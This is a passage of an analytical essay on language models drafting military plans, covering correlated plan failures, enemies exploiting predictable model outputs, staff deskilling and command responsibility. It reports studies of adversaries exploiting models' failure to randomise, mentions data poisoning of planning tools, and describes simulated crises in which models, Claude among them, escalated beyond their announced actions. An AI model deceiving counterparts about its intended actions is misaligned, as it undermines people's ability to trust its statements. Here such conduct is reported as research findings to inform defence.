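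Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that such scores can be high even when the ideas differ. When two answers to the same question expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief, the pair typically scored about 0.7. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But neither team has a baseline for how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the replies came from language models.

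Training may explain part of the sameness. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that one measure of variety was 62 percent lower in models fine-tuned for reasoning than in their raw versions.

### Do different prompts or models restore variety?

Planners writing in War on the Rocks found models most obviously valuable for divergent thinking, when a team wants many different ideas. Sameness would be especially harmful there. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which stories written with AI help received higher ratings for creativity but were more like one another.

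Varied prompts can help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended the experiment by taking plot ideas from ten different AI personas, and the resulting stories were about as varied as stories people wrote without AI. Rewording the prompt has had more mixed results. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or the metaphor that most models would choose. This cut the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

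Two plans can look different and still share a hidden flaw. One might attack from the north and the other from the south, with both relying on the same wrong fuel figure. Computer code is a useful comparison because tests show exactly where each program fails. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then combined programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24 percent for five programs from the same model.

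Changing the prompt, even to request unconventional solutions, made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value a problem allowed. If the same is true of plans, those based on shared drafts would be most likely to fail together in unfamiliar conditions, when a force most needs a second opinion.

Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but they measured whether wrong answers matched, whereas Nogueira and colleagues measured whether failures fell on the same tests. It is unclear whether better models will share more or fewer of their planning errors.

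Using models that are even partly independent could make it less likely that most plans fail together. Suppose five of the ten headquarters use one model and five use another, and each model fails 10 percent of the time. If the models fail independently, the chance that six or more plans fail is 1 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single shared model, though the average number of failed plans is still one. If half of each model's failures are common to both, the chance is 5.3 percent. GenAI.mil already offers models from three companies, so assigning different ones to different headquarters might cost little.

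A second model is a less dependable judge of the first. Kim and colleagues found that models used to grade others overrate those less accurate than themselves, because a grader marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake.

### Staffs share mistakes too

Defenders of shared drafts can reply that staffs were never independent. Officers attend the same staff colleges, follow the same seven steps and learn from the same manuals. In the last row of the table, a shared flaw occurs 10 percent of the time, and the staffs do no better than the model on any measure. A correlation of only about 0.26 between the staffs' failures is enough to produce this result, because their plans already fail more often than the model's.

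People working independently still make some of the same errors. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without communicating, and their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). Two or more of their 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions. A vague order from corps could similarly lead ten staffs, or a model writing ten drafts, to make the same mistake. Combining programs still helped, as single programs averaged 387 failures and votes among three programs averaged 131.

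The reply shows that staffs share some errors, but not that they share as many as headquarters using one model would. If the corps's intelligence is wrong, staff plans and model drafts will both suffer, so that risk doesn't favour either. Models have also learned from published doctrine, so a model's draft may have doctrine's blind spots as well as its own. Staffs also differ in local knowledge. One has an engineer who has inspected the southern bridge, and another has a commander who has fought over similar ground.

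Researchers could settle the comparison by giving the same missions to staffs working independently, staffs starting from a model's draft, and models alone. They would then count how often two plans in each group failed on the same mission, because measuring how similar the plans' wording is would not show whether they fail together. The staffs starting from a draft are the most important group, because their edits might remove a shared flaw or leave it in place.

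Counting disasters would take too long. To distinguish reliably between a 5 percent and a 10 percent chance that most of ten plans fail, researchers would need roughly 400 missions for each way of planning. Counting shared omissions is more practical, since each plan offers many chances to miss something. *MA-Bench* already has the requirements and the models' results, but it has no briefs written by people, partly because each would take a planning team a week or more. Briefs from even five staffs on each of its ten crises would give a first estimate of whether two staffs miss the same requirement less often than two briefs from the same model do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) takes a similar approach to forecasting, where researchers can check for correlated AI errors once outcomes are known.

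## Could an enemy exploit plans it can predict?

An enemy could in principle exploit a predictable plan by defending where it expects the attack, so a plan that scores best in a trial may do worse in war. Language models usually give the same answer to the same question, and opponents in simple games have taken advantage of this. But nobody has published a test in which one side used a model to predict the other side's military plans, and people can be just as easy to predict. Whether people or models write the drafts, a staff can protect itself by preparing more than one good plan and keeping its choice between them secret.

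### North or south

Suppose a division can attack by a northern or a southern route, and the enemy can defend only one. The table shows the chance that the attack succeeds.

| The division goes | Enemy defends north | Enemy defends south |
|---|---|---|
| North | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| South | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Against an enemy that defends each route half the time, an attack succeeds 55 percent of the time going north and 40 percent going south. Trials against such an enemy, which doesn't react to the division's habits, will favour north, and a model that learned from them might recommend north every time. Once the enemy knows that, it will defend north, and the attack will succeed only 30 percent of the time.

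The division can do better by choosing its route at random, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. If it goes north with probability *p*, its chance of success is 0.6 − 0.3*p* when the enemy defends north and 0.2 + 0.6*p* when the enemy defends south. The two are equal, at about 0.47, when *p* is 4/9. Knowing these odds doesn't help the enemy unless it also knows which route the division has chosen.

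If the enemy isn't predicting plans and defends north less than two thirds of the time, always going north works better than mixing. Against an enemy that splits its defence evenly, mixing does about eight percentage points worse.

Improving a route can also, counterintuitively, mean that the division should use it less. Suppose engineers improve the northern road, so that an attack there succeeds 90 percent of the time when the enemy leaves it undefended, up from 80. The division should now go north 40 percent of the time instead of 44. Leaving the north open has become more dangerous for the enemy, so it would always defend there unless the division used the route less.

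The trials described earlier didn't measure how much an enemy gains by predicting a plan, because they scored plans for viability or played them against a scripted enemy. A model that plans well enough can make up for being predictable. If its detailed planning added 17 points to every figure in the table, always going north would succeed 47 percent of the time even against an enemy that knew the route. But the division would succeed 64 percent of the time if the model planned both routes equally well and the division mixed between them. For that, the staff has to ask for a good plan for each route before it settles on one.

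### What the enemy would need

An enemy could use a language model to predict a plan only if it had the same model or a similar one, it knew roughly what the staff had told the model, and the staff had changed little in the draft.

The model is probably the easiest of these to get. The Department of War has announced which companies' models are on GenAI.mil, and the public can use commercial versions of them, although the government versions may behave differently. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's Claude was integrated into the Maven Smart System, a US military intelligence platform. An enemy could also build an imitation. Schroder and colleagues fine-tuned the model in their battalion planning tool on operational manuals and other military documents, and many US manuals are public. COA-GPT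 has doctrine in its prompts, which Gallitelli considers an advantage because its plans then depend less on individual planners' skill. But this also makes the plans easier to guess for an enemy that has read the same doctrine.

The inputs are harder to get, since the enemy probably has none of the documents that the major in the midnight example gave the model. But it knows its own positions, and it can study the ground and observe some of the division's units. Staffs routinely make this kind of forecast themselves. Park and colleagues explain that planning depends heavily on predicting what the enemy will do, and that a wrong prediction can ruin the plan.

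An enemy would find it harder to reconstruct a long exchange with a language model than a single prompt. A planner at U.S. Forces Japan writes in War on the Rocks that the staff there used language models throughout live campaign planning, for drafting, reframing and repeated revision. An enemy would have to guess many of those steps.

The enemy may not need to guess the staff's inputs to the model very well. Suppose the division always goes north. The enemy's copy of the model predicts this 90 percent of the time with good inputs and half the time with poor ones. The enemy then needs good inputs only about 42 percent of the time to predict the route more than two-thirds of the time, and above that rate the division would do better to vary its route unpredictably.

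Occasional changes by the staff don't help much either. If the enemy always defends north, a staff that overrules the draft and goes south one time in five raises its success rate only from 30 to 36 percent.

### Models that work out the odds and ignore them

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six current models on a game similar to the two-route example. One player wins more by matching the other's choice, and the other wins more by avoiding a match. If the first player's prize for matching on one option goes up, that player should still choose it half the time, for the same reason as with the improved road. But when the prize was eight times the basic amount, models that reasoned before answering chose that option in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies.

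The models often chose a single option even after calculating the right odds for mixing their options. Foster read 48 replies from three of the models in detail, and in every one the model calculated a mix but then argued for a single option. In one reply, the model wrote that it ought to be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

An opponent could exploit this. For each prompt, Foster used half of the model's replies to choose the opponent's best response and the other half to test it. The opponent earned 16 to 56 percent more than it would have if both sides had played correctly. For the three commercial models, it needed only five replies per prompt. When given the same prompt, two copies of the same model in the matching role chose the same option at least 90 percent of the time, with one exception at 57 percent.

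The models in the matching role also nearly always chose the option listed first when the two were equally attractive. An enemy wouldn't know which route the major had listed first, so it could easily predict the wrong one. But a division shouldn't take a route just because it was listed first.

When Foster told the models what odds to use, a random number generator cut their average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to between 1 and 3. The generator helped less in the game itself, where the models also had to work out the odds. An opponent could still gain 4 to 14 percent against four of the models, though it had no clear advantage over the other two. The models could choose whether to use the generator. Gemma 4 used it in 98 percent of decisions when the prizes were balanced but in only 7 percent when one prize was larger, which is when predictable play hurt it most.

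Asking a model to vary its choices may create another pattern. When Foster showed six models their earlier choices and told them to pick each option half the time, five of them switched options in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. If a staff showed a model its last few attacks and asked for a less predictable plan, the model might just alternate between routes.

Earlier models had the same weakness. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" 49 percent of the time, and the models answered "0" almost every time. Models that wrote a short program to make the draw got the odds right. In *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025), stronger models could be prompted to play more randomly but stopped doing so against weaker opponents. Playing less randomly is a good choice if the opponent is weaker, but a staff may not know whether its enemy is.

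*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) reports the closest test to facing an enemy with the same model. A model repeatedly chose a hiding place, and a program with access to the model's probabilities searched the most likely one. A player who hid at random would escape about 86 percent of the time. The larger of two Llama models escaped 76 percent of the time in its raw version, but only 31 percent in the version tuned to follow instructions. These models are now old, and the program had a perfect copy of the model and its inputs, which an enemy is unlikely to have.

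All these games have a short list of options, whereas a course of action has hundreds of details. The enemy couldn't predict them all, but predicting the main route and the hour of the attack might be enough to exploit the plan.

### Forecasting a rival in a crisis

Models have also tried to predict one another in longer contests. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. On each turn, each model forecast its rival's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its actual one, which could differ. The scale of actions ran from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). Depending on the model, 51 to 66 percent of forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's actual move. Some of this accuracy may have been easy to achieve, since rivals often do much the same thing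 two turns in a row.

The forecasts sometimes failed badly when a rival changed its behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost every one it played against the other two models. In games with a deadline, it escalated much further and won six of eight. In one 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only reason for the change.

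An enemy that relies on forecasts therefore also takes a risk. If the division knows the enemy expects it in the north, it can go south and succeed 60 percent of the time instead of 30. Even a visible pattern of deception can work. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70 percent of the time. Its rivals could see its recent record but didn't adjust.

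None of Payne's models chose any of the eight concessions on the scale, even when losing. An enemy that knew this might count on an opponent advised by such a model to make no concessions. But these models were playing heads of state in a contest for territory, and a model planning a division's river crossing may behave differently.

Older results are less useful. Payne reports that in 2024 Lamparth and colleagues found the models of that time more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis and unable to account for meaningful differences between opponents. The newer models in Payne's study did distinguish between rivals, describing GPT-5.2 as a habitual bluffer and Gemini as erratic.

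No one has published an equivalent military test, in which one staff plans with a model and an opposing team uses the same model to predict the plan. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret; Park and colleagues report that security restrictions leave few public evaluations of complete planning systems. Gallitelli recommends live exercises in which both sides plan with AI. Organisers could also vary how much the opposing team knows, from the staff's full inputs to only what the team's own scouts can see, to measure how quickly its predictions get worse as it has less information.

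### Feeding the staff a false picture

An enemy that can't predict a plan may still influence it. If it makes the southern route look weakly held, it may tempt a division to attack there, whether a person or a model writes the draft. A model may be easier to fool than a human planner when the evidence against a report isn't in its files. The planner may remember, for example, that the same source was wrong last month. But a model may detect contradictions between reports in a long file that a tired planner could miss.

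Someone could also tamper with the documents a planning tool uses or the data its model learned from. Gallitelli cites research by the Swedish Defence Research Agency on tampering with training data, known as data poisoning, and concludes that specialist teams should keep testing AI systems after armed forces start using them.

A plans cell can check how much a draft depends on one doubtful report, even though it can't inspect the model's training data. It could ask for several drafts with the report and several without it, because a single pair might differ by chance. If removing the report usually moves the attack from south to north, somebody should confirm the report before the commander relies on it.

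### Unusual options and red teams

A staff can also ask a model for many different plans. Gallitelli estimates that COA-GPT can produce dozens of options from the same starting point, while a human staff usually has time to evaluate two or three. But extra options don't make the staff unpredictable if it always picks the one with the highest score, because an enemy with a similar model can work out which one that is. The final choice has to depend on something the enemy doesn't have, such as private information or a random draw. Foster recommends giving the model the right odds, where they are known, along with a random number generator.

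The unusual options also have to be reasonably good. Suppose the division finds a western route that succeeds 50 percent of the time if undefended and 10 percent if defended, and the enemy can still defend only one route. The best mix of all three routes raises the division's guaranteed chance of success only from 47 to 48 percent. If the western route succeeded only 40 percent of the time when undefended, it wouldn't be worth including in the mix.

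Another safeguard is a red team, a group that challenges a plan before the enemy does. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, distinguishes red teaming from wargaming because a red team questions the assumptions behind a plan. A plan that puts the reserve in the south could do well in every wargame only because the players all assume that the southern bridge can carry tanks.

The US military has cut back on this work. The Army opened a school for red teaming in 2004 and closed it in 2021 without naming a successor. According to Gerber, many commands kept cells that imitate the enemy but disbanded the teams that examined their own side's reasoning. Gerber thinks these teams are needed more now that AI is entering planning, because models can produce confident-sounding plans from unchecked assumptions.

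A red team can be right without changing the plan. Gerber served on US Central Command's red team, which in 2013 questioned the command's assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban and that the Syrian government would soon fall. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and the Syrian government lasted until December 2024. The planners had accepted that the team might be right, but they had no process for turning its warnings into formal alternative plans. These examples support the proposal that planners should have to write down why they reject a red team's findings, but Gerber picked them with hindsight, so they don't show how often red teams are right.

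Gerber responds to the complaint that red teams take too long by arguing that mistakes are far harder to correct during an operation. That is more persuasive for war plans that commands revise over years than for a plan that a cell must finish overnight. But even that cell could give a model to an officer who hasn't seen the plan, along with only the information the enemy probably has, and ask the officer to guess the route and time of the attack. If the officer guesses both within half an hour, the enemy might guess them too.

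### Less predictable, or only different?

A plan that differs from the model's draft will surprise an enemy that relies on the model, but it may not surprise one that knows the staff. If the staff goes south whenever the model recommends north, an enemy that learns this habit can run the model, defend the other route and hold the division to a 20 percent chance of success.

People aren't naturally good at being unpredictable. In the 2001 experiment on which Foster based the matching game, 96 percent of the human players chose the option with the largest prize, about the same share as the models. Foster also cites studies showing that professional tennis players and footballers taking penalties come closer to the right mix of choices. They face the same choice many times against opponents who exploit any pattern, whereas a division's planners may plan only one or two river crossings in a war.

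A staff's own draft has two advantages over a model's. An enemy can easily put thousands of test questions to a model, but not to the division's planners. The planners may also know things that aren't in any file, such as the intelligence planner's doubt about the southern bridge. An enemy that didn't know about this doubt would find it hard to predict that the reserve would be in the north. But an enemy that had already driven its own tanks over the bridge would know how much weight the bridge could carry, and might guess what the planner was worried about.

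## Do staffs lose planning skill if the model drafts first?

Staffs will probably lose some skill, but the evidence comes mostly from other jobs and doesn't show how much. Experienced doctors in Poland found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI after their clinics introduced it, though a later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. There is stronger evidence that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them. Letting the model draft first can still be the better choice if the staff stays good at finding faults in drafts. Practicing without the model might preserve that skill, if headquarters make time for it.

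### Forgetting, never learning and checking badly

The planner who doubts the southern bridge probably learned to ask about bridges by planning other crossings. If the model drafts first for years, a lieutenant colonel who once planned well may forget how to build a plan from scratch, and a captain who arrived later may never learn. Both may also get worse at spotting flaws in a draft. All of this is deskilling, though *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper by the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls the captain's problem "never-skilling".

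Losing planning skill, or never learning it, matters most when a staff has to plan alone, either because jamming has cut its link to the model or because the problem is so new that the model's drafts are poor. An army whose model never failed could let its staffs lose the skill of drafting plans, much as most offices have lost shorthand.

Poor checking matters even if the link to the model never fails, as long as some drafts contain serious faults. A better model may make checking worse, because planners who rarely see faults get little practice at finding them.

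A planner who has had to work out how long a reserve takes to reach a river is more likely to notice when a model's draft allows too little time, such as six hours. Staffs that stop drafting might therefore get worse at checking. But checking might be a separate skill that survives without drafting, just as an editor can spot a weak chapter without being able to write a novel.

### Experienced doctors and pilots

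The best-known evidence of forgetting comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced an AI tool for spotting growths, then used it on some days and not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 28 years' experience. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the change and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

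The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more of the patients on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have found less because they were busier or more tired. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which would have helped distinguish rushing from lost skill.

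Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, below the 28.4 percent they had found before the clinics had the tool. Randomised trials of such tools show an average gain of about eight points, so something other than deskilling may have lowered detection in the later period. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the trials overstated the gain because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without AI.

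Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A headquarters might correct a lazy habit by telling planners that the model is down and they must plan without it, whereas a lost skill requires retraining.

The Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues measured how often each doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres before using AI, while using it and after stopping.

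| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last, after adjustment for differences between patients. The inexperienced doctors did better with the AI, but the trial found no clear sign that they had learned from it.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. A plans cell that loses its link for one night is more like the Polish clinics, because it has no time to recover. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss. Its results for experienced doctors are compatible with anything from a fall of about five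 points to a rise of about two. The inexperienced doctors had gained over a year of practice by the end, which could have hidden some deskilling.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than military staffs have worked with language models. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation removed. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding the next navigation step and noticing failed instruments after the experimenters had secretly disabled the warnings. When they navigated without the flight computer, they strayed from their assigned altitude in five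 of 32 cases, by an average of 4,686 feet.

The experiment had no scores from before these pilots relied on automation, so it can't show how much skill they had lost. Its results do fit a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, described by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their handling skill, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position got significantly worse. However, *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 airline pilots, found that fine control of the aircraft also erodes when pilots get little practice. Planning a river crossing is nearly all mental work, so pilots' navigation is probably a better guide to it than their handling of the controls.

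### What beginners miss

Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

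The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI encountered and fixed more errors. If so, people learn to check work partly by doing it, which is a reason not to treat drafting and checking as separate skills. A captain who has never drafted a fuel plan may be poorly prepared to check one drafted by a model.

How the programmers used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or verify their code averaged 24 percent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result averaged 86 percent, though a sample of two is weak evidence. The programmers chose their own methods, so the more motivated learners may have chosen the better ones.

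A captain who starts from the model's draft could copy the 86 percent group by asking why the reserve is in the south and what would have to change for the north to be better. This would restore some of the learning lost when the model drafts first.

AI help can also make people give up sooner once it is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people, in which some participants used GPT-5 for ten or fifteen minutes and then lost it without warning. In the larger of two experiments on fractions, they solved 71 percent of the remaining problems, compared with 77 percent for people who never had it. In reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent, and people who had lost the AI skipped more questions. The skipping may not carry over to a headquarters, because participants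 faced no penalty for it and a staff can't skip an order from corps. Liu and colleagues also didn't test whether the effect lasts beyond the session.

A longer experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) supports the same conclusion. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) recounts that about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students who had GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the others in practice, but 17 percent worse in a later exam taken without it. Liu and colleagues note that a version designed as a tutor avoided part of this harm.

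None of these people were officers. The staff college experiment described earlier, in which two students with AI agents did the work of 14, compared the groups' briefings and hours but not what they learned. This gap is common. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of AI use in real work show how people apply skills they already have, while experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. An army that tracks planning time and the viability of plans would see the benefits of model-first planning long before it saw any loss of skill.

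### Can training make up for it?

Defenders of model-first planning can reply that staffs should practise drafting in training, so that real operations don't have to use worse plans for the sake of practice. Soldiers already train for many things they hope never to do in war. *Operational Art In The Digital Age* (Hochfellner, 2026) proposes planning exercises with compulsory pauses for reflection to keep officers' judgment independent. The transplant society recommends periodic "AI-off" practice for doctors, and the brigade that took its AI tools to Fort Polk advises rehearsing without them. These recommendations are not evidence that such practice works.

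Training works only if it is frequent enough, resembles real planning and includes someone who can tell the staff what it got wrong. American pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly under visual rules if they carry no passengers, but only six months under instrument rules, which demand more mental work. Armies would need similar limits for planning. In the 1971 study, four months without practice was enough to damage pilots' mental skills.

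Planners also have to do the training. Many airlines let pilots turn off the automation to practise. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 flew with the autopilot off at least sometimes, but only two of them also turned off the other aids. None practised navigating with the older radio equipment, although all had trained on it. If a headquarters only permits planners to draft without the model, they may seldom do it.

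Letting the model draft first may take away less practice than it seems to. Scott complains that one person often writes a battalion's whole plan, and Brender complains that staffs write one real option and two throwaway options. Both complaints suggest that many officers don't draft much now. Two serious exercises a year without the model, with every officer writing an option, might give a captain more practice than the current system.

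Another reply is that the model frees planners for harder judgments, such as whether the attack is worth its likely losses, but that requires them to spend the time that way. Casner and colleagues asked pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. Pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the automation on, and 7 percent of the time when they flew by hand without the main aids. Those whose minds wandered more under automation also tended to do worse on the mental tasks without it. In the midnight cell, someone would have to assign the freed hour to a specific question, such as what happens if the enemy attacks from the north.

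Planners may also need the skills that the model has replaced to make harder judgments. A planner who has never worked out a fuel estimate may have little sense of which risks are worth taking. The experiments on programmers and students can't show whether this is true, because they tested understanding shortly after the task.

### A gain this year and a loss next year

Suppose a headquarters plans 100 missions a year for two years, and each year the model's drafts for 20 of them have serious faults. A skilled staff that starts from the drafts catches 80 percent of the faults, so four bad plans get through. A staff that drafts first keeps its skills but sticks too closely to its own weaker plans, and six bad plans get through each year. In the first year, starting from the model's drafts therefore lets through two fewer bad plans.

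By the second year, the model-first staff has lost a share *d* of its ability to catch faults. The number of bad plans that year is

*20 × (1 − 0.8 × (1 − d)) = 4 + 16d*

| Approach | Bad plans, year 1 | Bad plans, year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff-first | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Model-first, no skill lost | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Model-first, 10% lost | 4 | 5.6 | 9.6 |
| Model-first, 25% lost | 4 | 8 | 12 |
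| Model-first, 40% lost | 4 | 10.4 | 14.4 |

The two approaches break even when the staff loses 25 percent of its ability to catch faults, so that it catches 60 percent of them instead of 80. If training cut the loss from 40 to 20 percent, the model-first total would fall from 14.4 to 11.2 bad plans, and model-first would be ahead again.

Over a longer period, a slower decline is enough to reverse the result. Over five years, model-first falls behind if the staff loses about 7 percent of its remaining ability each year. Losing the link to the model also lowers the break-even loss. Suppose the model is unavailable for ten missions in the second year, and a staff out of practice produces five bad plans for those missions, while a staff that has kept drafting produces three. The break-even loss over two years then falls from 25 to 12.5 percent.

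If the model improves, the staff can lose more of its checking ability before model-first falls behind. The limit is 37.5 percent if only ten drafts have serious faults in the second year and the staff-first total for that year also halves, to three.

The Polish doctors' detection rate fell 21 percent from its earlier level, and the programmers with AI scored about a quarter lower than those without. Neither study measured how well people find faults in a machine's draft after a year of relying on it. The 25 percent limit comes from invented numbers, so its closeness to both figures is a coincidence. An army could measure fault-finding by randomly assigning some plans cells to draft first and others to start from the model's draft. Every cell would check a draft with planted faults at the start of the year and a different one at the end, and also plan one mission without the model.

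### Fewer people, more expertise

If a model saves staff time, armies also have a reason to cut staffs. Richards and Arrington argue for smaller headquarters with more expertise per officer, which could disperse more easily and would give off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. They propose shrinking the part of the staff that produces information, starting with running estimates (each section's continuously updated assessment of the situation), and largely keeping the part that coordinates it.

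They also warn that a small staff may lack the depth to survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief in a crisis. Suppose three officers in a headquarters can each draft a plan without the model, and each has a 20 percent chance of being killed, wounded or out of contact. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.8 percent. If the headquarters keeps only its best planner, and dispersal halves that officer's risk, the chance of having no such planner is still 10 percent. But if the three officers share a tent, one missile can hit all three, so the extra planners add little protection. A smaller staff that spreads out its remaining experts could then be safer.

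Wars can also need more staff than peacetime headquarters have. According to War on the Rocks' *The Next Task Force Smith*, US Central Command had 1,199 staff in late 2001, close to its authorised strength, and had to bring in another 1,246 from across the military as the war in Afghanistan began. A model might now do some of their work. If it couldn't, a force that had cut staff at every headquarters would have fewer trained planners to lend.

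Cutting the junior jobs could also reduce the supply of experts. A captain who maintains a running estimate learns how fuel, roads and enemy movements affect one another, and some of those captains become the planners a small staff would depend on. If the model takes over the estimates, armies will need another way to teach this, and they may not notice a shortage of experts until the current ones leave.

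Richards and Arrington propose that the Pentagon test alternative staff designs in one headquarters. Such a test would reveal most on a day when the organisers cut the link to the model, removed a section chief and gave the remaining officers until morning to produce a plan.

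## Who answers for a plan the staff did not write?

Armies hold commanders responsible for plans that other people write, so the commander still answers for a plan that a model drafted. But there may be nobody who can explain that plan, or the commander may have no other plan to choose. An independent draft helps with both problems, though there are other ways to solve them. A staff needs a good reason to reject a model's plan that would probably kill fewer people. The main US policy on human judgment covers weapons, not planning aids, and no court appears to have ruled on a military plan that a model drafted.

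### The commander decides and the staff advises

In US Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for the result. The 1997 staff manual mentioned earlier made the commander alone responsible for everything the staff does or fails to do, and *Mission Command*, the Army's 2019 doctrine on command, keeps the principle. NATO doctrine also lets commanders delegate authority without giving up their overall responsibility. Under AJP-5, the alliance's doctrine for planning operations, the commander guides the planning and the staff does most of it.

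The staff's duty is to give sound advice, including advice the commander may not want to hear. Before a US Army staff presents a course of action, it should check that the option is feasible, suitable, complete, different enough from the others, and acceptable, meaning that the likely gain justifies the losses and risk. A model can estimate the losses, but a person has to decide whether the gain is worth them.

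Generals have always answered for plans they didn't write. The general in the midnight example wouldn't have drafted the plan without the model either, but could have questioned the planners who had done the reasoning. When the model drafts the plan, the planners at the briefing may know little more than the general about why the reserve is in the south.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with its human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That settles whom to blame, but not whether those people could explain the plan or had any real alternative to it.

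### Blame, explanation and choice

Blaming someone takes only a rule that names the responsible person. Commanders can lose their jobs over mistakes they knew nothing about.

Planners need to understand a choice to explain it. Suppose they adopt a model's draft that puts the reserve in the south, the counterattack comes from the north, and the corps commander asks why the reserve wasn't there. The planners can repeat the draft's reasons, such as a shorter road and a report of enemy tanks nearby. But they can't explain why they rejected the north, because they never made that decision. An officer who inherits a plan from a predecessor has the same problem at first, and solves it by questioning the analysis and working through the alternatives. The planners could do the same with a model's draft before they brief it. Asking the model afterwards is less useful, because it will write a new explanation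 that may not match what led it to choose the south.

To reject a plan, a commander needs authority, time and another workable plan. The general had the authority to reject the midnight plan but had no other finished plan by morning, and sending the cell back to work could have delayed the crossing. The cell's northern option would have given the general a real choice if the planners had finished it. A second model draft with the reserve in the north might have done the same, even though nobody on the staff would have written it. A staff that writes one serious option and two token ones gives its commander little choice, even if people wrote all three.

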